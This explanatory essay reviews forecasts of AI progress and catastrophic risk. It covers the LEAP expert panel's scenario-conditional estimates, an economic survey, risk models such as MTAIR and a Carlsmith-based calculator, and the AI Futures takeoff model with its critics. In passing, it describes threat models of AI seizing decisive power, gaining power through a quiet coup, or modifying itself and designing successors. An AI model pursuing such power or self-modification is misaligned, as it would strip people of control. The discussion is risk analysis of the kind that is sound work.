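Molly (2025), who works at Metaculus, turns this problem into a general objection in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*. Molly argues that people often disagree because they think with different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of the world. *Roots of Disagreement* gave everyone the same list of conditions and compared how much each one mattered to them, but a condition may be a natural unit of thought for one person and an awkward mixture of several things for another.

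In Molly's example, Arjun reasons from how competent he thinks institutions are in general, so two questions about how governments would handle different crises are nearly the same question to him. Bernice judges each crisis separately, so she needs both answers. If a survey assigns each question a value of information, readers can't tell from the scores that Arjun would learn almost nothing from the second answer once he had the first.

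In *Conditional Trees*, the experts and superforecasters probably interpreted one condition differently. On average, supposing that no aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 made the experts more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters pictured a world with no artificial general intelligence of any kind. The study had defined the condition in detail, so more careful wording might not have helped.

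Molly proposes that each person build their own tree and then put probabilities on the other's. Arjun and Bernice could then see whether they disagree about a probability, about how much an event matters, or about which events belong together. The figures would be harder to compare, because two people with different trees would be answering different questions. The method would also take a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues already found it difficult to keep experts involved once the interviews ended and the rating began.

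## Expert forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's largest AI project, gives hundreds of people the same scenarios, whereas Molly's proposal lets each forecaster build a tree from their own concepts. Since June 2025, LEAP has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. For many questions, respondents give one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The institute's researchers and several outside economists also used the scenarios in a separate survey to find out whether people disagree more about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

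### Three scenarios for 2030

According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, the expert panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The same questions also go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The surveys will continue through 2028, and most questions have answers that the institute can check later.

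| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Software | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
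| Robots | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if an AI system can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human. Because progress may be uneven, panelists judge which scenario best matches progress overall. "Rapid" therefore includes progress much faster than the scenario describes, and "slow" includes no progress at all.

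*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's first three waves came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Catastrophe in a slow world and a rapid one

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI-related catastrophes, meaning ones that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

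| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's headline said that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. The gap in percentage points instead grows over time, from less than one point in 2030 to eight points in 2100.

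This outcome differs from the existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument. It would include a disaster that killed a billion people, even if civilization recovered, but not a permanent AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive.

The scenarios also stop in 2030, so the figures for 2100 average over everything that could happen in the following 70 years. An expert who supposes slow progress until 2030 may still expect AI far beyond human ability by 2050, and part of the 2% probably comes from such futures. The difference between the two columns is therefore closer to the difference between early and late arrival of powerful AI than to the difference between having it and not having it. Carlsmith's estimate lacked a comparison of early and late arrival.

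Readers can combine the estimates with their own weights, using the law of total probability. Suppose, to keep things simple, that progress can only be slow or rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a weight of 10% gets a risk by 2100 of

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

and someone who gives it 60% gets

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

Like Vera and Tom, these two readers differ only in their weights. Every ten points of weight a reader moves from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the total.

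The example leaves out the moderate scenario because the institute's summary gives no catastrophe estimate for it. This is a serious omission because experts consider moderate progress the most likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LEAP's February 2026 wave the median expert gave it about 50%, compared with 24% for slow progress and 20% for rapid. For a reader who assigns weights of 30% to slow, 50% to moderate and 20% to rapid progress, the slow and rapid cases contribute 2.6 percentage points to the total risk, and the moderate case contributes half of its own risk. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total is between 3.6% and 7.6%. That four-point range is about as large as the difference between using a 10% and a 60% weight in the simpler example.

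The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that other causes add about five percentage points in both scenarios, so nearly all the extra risk under rapid progress comes from AI. Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate AI risk from other risks, because they expected AI to contribute to almost any catastrophe.

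### Whether speed causes the difference

The 10% risk in the table reflects everything an expert would infer from learning that progress had been rapid, and a rapid world probably differs from a slow one in more than speed. Progress might be rapid because governments chose not to regulate AI, or because the United States and China were racing each other, and either could make a catastrophe more likely at any given speed. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

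The risk under slow progress also depends on why progress is slow. Dangerous systems may be decades away if today's methods stop working, but if governments slow development by law, a company or another country could still use those methods. A deliberate slowdown might also come with better safeguards than an accidental one. To judge such a law, a minister needs risk estimates with and without it that assume the same technical facts, and LEAP's scenarios don't provide them.

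The panelists' written explanations support part of the causal claim. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 10% estimate therefore allows for the possibility of protective action.

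### The economic survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave the same three scenarios to a different group between October 2025 and February 2026, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published their working paper in March. The final sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

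The researchers invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, the Forecasting Research Institute described the participating economists as "leading economists". That is generous, since only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and most had never published in one of the top five journals.

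Respondents gave an unconditional forecast for each economic outcome, a forecast for each scenario, and the probability of each scenario. The researchers checked that the probabilities added up to 100% and that the forecasts were compatible. Someone who expects growth of at least 3% in every scenario, for instance, can't expect 2% overall. When answers failed a check, the researchers invited the respondent to revise them, and for some checks they discarded answers that the respondent left unchanged. The corrections made little difference to the group results.

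On average, the economists put the probability of slow progress at 38.6%, moderate progress at 47.4% and rapid progress at 14.0%. Superforecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 12.6%, and the public put it at 18.1%. The next table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62% at the time of the survey.

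| Economists' median forecast | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

These figures fit together well. Weighting the three growth forecasts for 2025–29 by the average scenario probabilities gives

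0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

which equals the economists' unconditional forecast. In the survey of Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, the superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their separate answers. Estimating an ordinary quantity such as growth is easier than estimating a very small probability, and the coherence checks may have helped as well.

The groups disagreed more in their conditional forecasts than in their unconditional ones. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, all four groups expected growth of 2.4% or 2.5% for 2025–29. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s and the median AI professional expected 5.3%. Both figures are far below the growth of around 30% a year that some researchers consider possible. The economists said they were cautious mainly because businesses take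 a long time to adopt new technology, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

The paper also shows how easily a difference between scenarios becomes a causal claim. By 2050, participation falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and 2.8 points in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI and, using an adult population of about 270 million, calculate that roughly 10 million jobs are lost. They attribute these losses to AI in the abstract, but add in a footnote that rapid and slow worlds probably differ in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

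### Four sources of variation

Economists' growth forecasts vary for several reasons, and the researchers worked out how much each one contributes. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be split into parts that add up exactly. They first turned each person's forecasts into a probability distribution for growth and pooled the distributions. Then they divided the variance of the pool into four parts:

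V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

In the formula, Y is growth, R is the scenario, I is a forecaster picked at random, V is variance and E is the average. The paper illustrates the formula with two invented forecasters, A and B. This analysis treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
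| Growth if rapid (standard deviation) | 8.0% (0.9) | 6.0% (0.9) |
| Growth if slow or moderate (standard deviation) | 2.0% (0.6) | 2.4% (0.6) |

On average, A and B give rapid progress a 25% probability. A considers it four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets 80% of the weight in the pooled forecast for the rapid scenario, which has a mean of 7.6%. The pooled mean for the other scenario is 2.24%, a difference of 5.36 points. The table below shows the four parts, with the results for real economists in the last column.

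| Source of variation | Calculation for A and B | Share for A and B | Share for economists' 2030 growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19 | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5.36² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 4.74 | 78.4% | 4.9% |
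| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 5.36² × 0.15² = 0.65 | 10.7% | 0.3% |

(The 0.15 in the last row is the distance between each forecaster's probability of rapid progress and their average of 25%.)

Unlike A and B, who disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is, the economists disagree mainly about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. This accounts for about fifty times as much variance as their disagreement over how likely the scenarios are. Together, the two kinds of disagreement make up 16.4% of the total variance. The other 83.6% is uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts.

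The same pattern appears in every group and for every outcome the researchers analyzed. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 61.7% in those of AI professionals. Disagreement about the scenarios accounts for less than 1% in both groups.

The economists disagree about AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement adds little variance because they expect similar growth in all the scenarios. For example, one economist might give rapid progress a 7% chance and another 20%, roughly the quartiles. The economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than in the other two scenarios, so these two overall forecasts would differ by about 0.13 points as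 a result.

Treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario also reduces the figure. The researchers had to combine them because they had asked for ranges only in the unconditional and rapid cases and inferred the rest. As a result, the analysis counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small. Median growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so an economist who gives slow progress a 17% chance and one who gives it 60% would differ by about a quarter of a point for this reason, while the middle half of the economists' unconditional forecasts covers a full point.

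The researchers excluded answers that implied an impossible distribution for the combined scenario. The share excluded for economists is 11–21% in the paper's text but about 6–16% in an appendix table. People who combined a high probability of rapid progress with a narrow overall range were the most likely to be excluded, so the exclusions may have removed some of the disagreement about AI.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

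The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compares published forecasts starting with Goldman Sachs's in March 2023. Karger and colleagues quote his view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If that is right, economists who agreed on how capable AI will become would largely agree about growth. Karger and colleagues accept that this fits some well-known disputes. For example, Daron Acemoglu, who expects small gains, and Anton Korinek, who has explored explosive growth, share much of the same theory but assume very different levels of AI capability.

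Surveyed economists who assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks still disagreed about how quickly businesses would adopt it, whether new jobs would replace the lost ones, and how governments would respond.

Karger and colleagues caution that people may read the same scenario differently. The rapid scenario combines research, software, writing and robotics, so two respondents could accept it while imagining different mixes of abilities. They could also imagine different amounts of progress, from barely enough to qualify as rapid to far more. The analysis would then attribute the resulting gap in their growth forecasts to disagreement about economics, when it came from different assumptions about AI. The researchers think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower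 progress in robotics. This partly eases the concern about the mix of abilities but doesn't show how far past the threshold each person imagined. Differing readings of one condition were also a problem in the METR pilot.

Cunningham and the survey may both be right, but about different groups of people. Cunningham compared forecasts from across the public debate, including some that predict very fast growth. The survey included few people with such views, and its analysis capped growth at 10% a year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent people in the industry with the most extreme expectations. Beliefs about AI ability probably explain more of the gap between Acemoglu and the head of an AI company than of the gap between two typical economists.

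The result concerns economic outcomes, not catastrophe, so the 0.3% and 16.1% figures are not evidence that experts who disagree about catastrophe agree about AI progress, or the reverse. The Wave 9 summary gives only medians, so readers can't repeat the analysis for its risk estimates. The closest evidence comes from Carlsmith's reviewers and the METR pilot, where people also disagreed widely after accepting the same premise. Those samples were much smaller, and their estimates differed by factors of hundreds or more.

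### Votes reported as probabilities

A reader who has no view on AI progress might borrow the LEAP panel's weights for each scenario. The survey behind the first published set asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. In November 2025, however, the institute reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mismatch. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

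Another forum member, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the answers can be. Adapting titotal's numbers slightly, suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

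By the same reasoning, an expert who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is about 4%. In the simplified example with two scenarios, a weight of 4% gives a catastrophe risk of 2.3% by 2100, and a weight of 23% gives 3.8%. The mistake affects only the weights, so the risk estimates of 2% and 10% for the two scenarios don't change.

The published numbers cannot be corrected, because nobody knows which question respondents thought they were answering. Some probably gave the probability of rapid progress and others the share of votes. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

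The institute corrected the wording in its report and its launch post. Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, who work on LEAP, defended the question itself. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the institute can count votes and so measure each forecaster's accuracy. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the results, since the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal thought this was fair but still considered the question one of the most important in the survey, and proposed asking for both a direct probability and a forecast of the panel's vote. The economic survey's scenario question asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. This avoids the confusion over vote shares, though the answer still depends partly on how reliable the respondent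 thinks the panel will be.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress for the lowest point on a scale, because it includes household robots that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until 2032. An expert who expects AI to stall can still choose "slow" as the nearest match, so readers can't tell whether the 2% risk applies to a world where AI has stalled or one where it does half of all day-long software jobs.

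A survey's headline can also leave out a condition. In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050. The heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reads as though experts think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives a chance of about 40%.

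### Benefits under the same scenarios

Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered benefits, without which the Wave 9 figures might make rapid progress look simply bad. The panel's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
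|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If progress is rapid, the median expert also expects the economies of rich countries to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice their recent rate. Growth in developing countries would stay close to 6%. Several panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off the usual route out of poverty. Forecasts of average life satisfaction worldwide hardly differed between scenarios. The recent score was 5.44 out of 10, and most median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6.

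Because both waves use the same scenarios, readers can roughly compare the benefits with the risks. Rapid progress is associated with 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050, and with a risk of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 that is eight percentage points higher. With a population of 8 billion, the added risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths, or about as many lives as would be saved in 56 years at the 2050 rate. This comparison ignores the ten extra years of life expectancy, which may well be the largest benefit, and assumes that the speed of progress causes the differences between the scenarios. It also involves a value judgment, since many people would refuse to accept a small chance of an enormous disaster in exchange for steady improvements in health.

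### The scenarios in late 2026

Some of LEAP's early forecasts about mathematics now look cautious. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the famously hard Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, by the end of 2030. They made these forecasts more than a year before the surge of new mathematics in October 2026.

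In software, AI nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In Wave 8, the starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

In LEAP's February 2026 wave, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the economic survey, which had started four months earlier. The two surveys had different participants, so the difference may not mean that economists changed their minds. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress were similar, at 3.0% in LEAP and 3.3% in the economic survey. When estimates are conditional, readers can update the probability of each scenario in response to news about the pace of AI and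 still use the estimates. For example, a reader who has raised the probability of rapid progress since the autumn can still use Wave 9's conditional estimate of 10%.

Uneven progress is harder to fit into these scenarios. The October surge in mathematics resembles the rapid scenario, in which AI does years of research in months or days, but it provides little evidence that robots will be able to work in any home by 2030. If AI research abilities advance rapidly and robotics doesn't, the panel might well vote for "moderate" in 2030. Yet such a world could be almost as risky as the rapid scenario if the danger comes mainly from AI that can do research. LEAP's estimates are for whole packages of abilities, so they can't show how much of the 10% comes from each ability.

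## Models in which the reader sets the assumptions about AI progress

LEAP's conditional estimates apply to three fixed scenarios, so a reader who expects something in between has to guess the corresponding estimate. An adjustable model lets users enter their own assumptions and calculates what follows from them. Some of these models output a risk of catastrophe. Others output only something that risk depends on, such as takeoff speed, and users still have to decide how dangerous a fast or slow takeoff would be. In both cases the modelers have decided how the assumptions combine to produce the result, and users can seldom change that.

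### A map of disputed premises

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is an attempt to map the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk in one diagram. Seven researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node is a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

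One side of the diagram contains broad premises, such as what human evolution suggests about intelligence and how quickly computer hardware will improve. These feed into estimates of how and when people will build high-level machine intelligence. The next part covers takeoff, which the project's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* splits into four questions, including whether AI will improve itself in an accelerating loop and whether its abilities could jump even without one. Other nodes cover alignment, which researchers might achieve beforehand or by correcting systems as they go. The arrows end at two kinds of catastrophe, one in which a single AI system or a coalition seizes decisive power and one in which people lose control gradually.

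In a linked model, a reader can change one assumption and the software recalculates everything that depends on it, provided that the model's builders specified those dependencies correctly. For example, if a reader becomes more confident that advanced AI will have goals of its own, it is then more plausible that AI systems will try to modify themselves or design successors. If they are able to, a very fast takeoff becomes more likely, and so does a catastrophe. Readers have to make such adjustments by hand in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

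The software needs numbers to do any of this, and the project never collected a full set from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that this was hard because experts disagree about what the basic terms mean. If asked for the date of high-level machine intelligence, they could be answering different questions. The team therefore began by asking people to sort cards with AI terms into piles and explain their groupings. It had tested this only on its own members and had not found a good way to summarize the results. Readers also needed a paid license for the Analytica software to edit the full model.

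### Six sliders

In 2023 some of the team joined executives of the company that makes Analytica to build a smaller model that does estimate the risk. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* presents it as a web page with a slider for the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. The page multiplies the six probabilities, and one example setting gives 0.37%. Users can also include the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, weight some reviewers more than others, and add general arguments that don't depend on Carlsmith's premises, such as the poor record of long-range predictions.

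The article gives the reviewers' median risk as 9.15%. The median of their own overall estimates is about 3%, according to the table in the section on Carlsmith. Multiplying the median answers to the six questions gives about 10%, so the model probably does something similar. The article also fits a probability distribution to the answers for each premise and combines the distributions, much as Bates did. By that calculation, half of all experts would put the risk below 1%. The reviewers' answers are the same in each case. A user who sets all six sliders may not notice that the summary of expert opinion beside them depends on a method someone else chose.

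At a workshop on the model, participants objected to the premises themselves. They thought it was odd to require a trillion dollars of damage as a stage, because an AI system could gain power legally or through a quiet coup. They also wanted to split the premise about alignment difficulty in two, since the chance that someone builds a misaligned system differs from the difficulty of building an aligned one. Readers can't express either objection by moving the sliders. Bates's criticism of Carlsmith's order of events also applies here.

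### Risk as a function of the arrival date

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a much simpler model to ask whether a later arrival of superintelligence would be safer. The model needs three numbers. The first is the risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022. McAleese roughly guessed 50%, between 10% for a world that has worked hard on alignment and 90% for one that has done nothing. The second is how much a year of alignment research reduces that risk, which McAleese guessed was one percentage point. The third is the risk from other dangers before superintelligence arrives, which matters because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from them.

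For that third number, McAleese used estimates by Toby Ord. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. Future technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, add about 8% over a century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. If superintelligence arrives in 2032, the model gives a 40% risk from AI and a little under 1% from everything else. If it arrives in 2062, the figures are 10% and about 3%.

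On these numbers, waiting is clearly safer, and it remains so under large changes to the inputs. Delay would make things worse only if a year of alignment research reduced AI risk by less than about 0.08 points. McAleese was more cautious about this conclusion because other technologies could cause sudden jumps in risk, which might come early.

A reader who accepts all three of McAleese's numbers can still get more than twice the risk by replacing the straight line with a different curve. McAleese considered diminishing returns, growth in the number of researchers and the advantage of working on systems that resemble the final ones, and guessed that these roughly cancel out. If each year of research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk, the first year still removes one percentage point, but the risk from AI in 2062 is 22% instead of 10%.

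Time is also the only thing that changes in the model. McAleese pointed out elsewhere in the paper that cheaper computers would let more groups build superintelligence, including some without safety teams. If hardware keeps improving during a delay, the delay could therefore be worth much less than a point a year.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach certain milestones and how fast it will progress, but doesn't estimate risk. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's argument, work on the model with several colleagues. Users can change its inputs on a website. Two milestones matter most here. The first is an Automated Coder, which can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The second is artificial superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as they are above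 the typical professional at virtually every mental task.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, the same measure of progress that METR used in its pilot. Three equations form the central loop:

E = C × S

R = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

E is effective compute, C is the computing power used for training, and S is software efficiency. R is research effort, the product of research taste T (how good researchers are at choosing and interpreting experiments) and the rate of experiments X. The third equation gives how fast software improves. The input β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, the percentage growth in efficiency slows as S rises.

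AI enters the loop through T and X. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and its research taste improves. Both raise research effort, which improves software and so raises effective compute again. But coding alone can't speed things up without limit, because experiments also need computers:

X = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments and L is coding labor, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and a is a share between 0 and 1. The median estimate for ρ is about −0.155. Any negative value means that unlimited labor with fixed compute produces only a limited number of experiments. The team is very unsure where this limit lies, and its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2 to about 200 times.

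Better research taste has no such bottleneck, so it can cause the fastest takeoffs. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. If compute stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, S, is proportional to S^(m−β). When m is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, but when m is smaller, progress slows unless compute increases. Takeoff speed therefore depends heavily on the difference between m and β, and nobody has measured either quantity well.

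To allow for uncertainty, the website draws each input from a range and runs the model many times. The table gives the results for Lifland's December 2025 inputs and his views after considering what the model leaves out.

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Superintelligence within a year of Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
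| Superintelligence within three years of Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the date later mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He adjusted his takeoff forecast to be faster because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production. His final 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2085.

### Changing the growth curve

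In the December 2025 version, the date of the Automated Coder depended on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. One input set whether the trend was exponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking equally long, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential trend, reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length and that an exponential trend never reaches an infinite time horizon.

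When he switched to an exponential trend and kept his other inputs, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the prediction moved up to 2030. He doubted that the other inputs should stay the same, because someone who changes the curve is interpreting time horizons differently and might also need to change the length of task that an Automated Coder must handle.

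Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this one input could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the input's value, and built an alternative model with 8 inputs instead of 33. In this model, if AI can do a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the human labor on those tasks by 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI does half the work and 100 when it does 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI R&D was 2032. The inputs that mattered most were β and how much better AI must become to take over further tasks.

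Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is reassuring about the time-horizon curve, which the smaller model leaves out, but less so about the rest, because both models use the same equation for software progress. Kwa also dropped research taste as a separate skill, so the smaller model can predict when AI automates research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

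### titotal's objection

The most detailed published criticism concerns an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project built for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff. The critic, titotal, is a computational physicist who later explained the error in the LEAP survey. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected mainly that the model's superexponential curve had little justification and largely determined the result.

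Suppose an AI company needs systems that can complete a month-long task (167 working hours), and the next doubling of the time horizon will take five months. The table shows how long the company must wait under two growth curves.

| Time horizon today | Each doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| One minute | 66 months | 38 months |
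| One second | 96 months | 43 months |

On the superexponential curve, the doubling times add up to less than 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, however many doublings there are, so every possible goal is less than 50 months away. A user who enters a starting ability 3,600 times lower delays the result by only 16 months. The choice of curve therefore removes most of the influence of the starting ability, which still looks like an important input.

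In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who had experimented with the code described setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. The blogger hadn't noticed how strange the curve was, or several other problems that titotal found, and being able to change this one assumption didn't reveal them.

Lifland had released a revised model on June 8, 2025, and checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but left most unanswered. Lifland admitted the model was imperfect but defended it as the "least bad" one available. He also argued that publishing it let others see where the forecasts came from and criticize them, as titotal had done. titotal applied a stricter standard, under which a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing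 data before anyone bases decisions on it.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection has some merit, because the data may not exist. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on the years before 2026 but doubted it was possible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. Unlike climate modelers, takeoff modelers can't yet check their most important feedback loop against past data. That is a good reason to trust the forecast dates less, and Lifland and Kokotajlo both say they don't fully trust them.

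### What the revisions changed

The December 2025 model supports titotal's general complaint better than any argument about curves. With every input set to its middle value, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five-year difference to four changes.

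| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labor | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

The first two changes, which accounted for three of the five years, altered the equations. Part of the first corrected a programming error, and another part corrected an assumption that software research doesn't get harder as it advances. The team hadn't realized that its equations implied this, so it could hardly have let users change it. Switching the old model to exponential growth would have moved the date only to September 2028, more than three years before the new prediction. The team said that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

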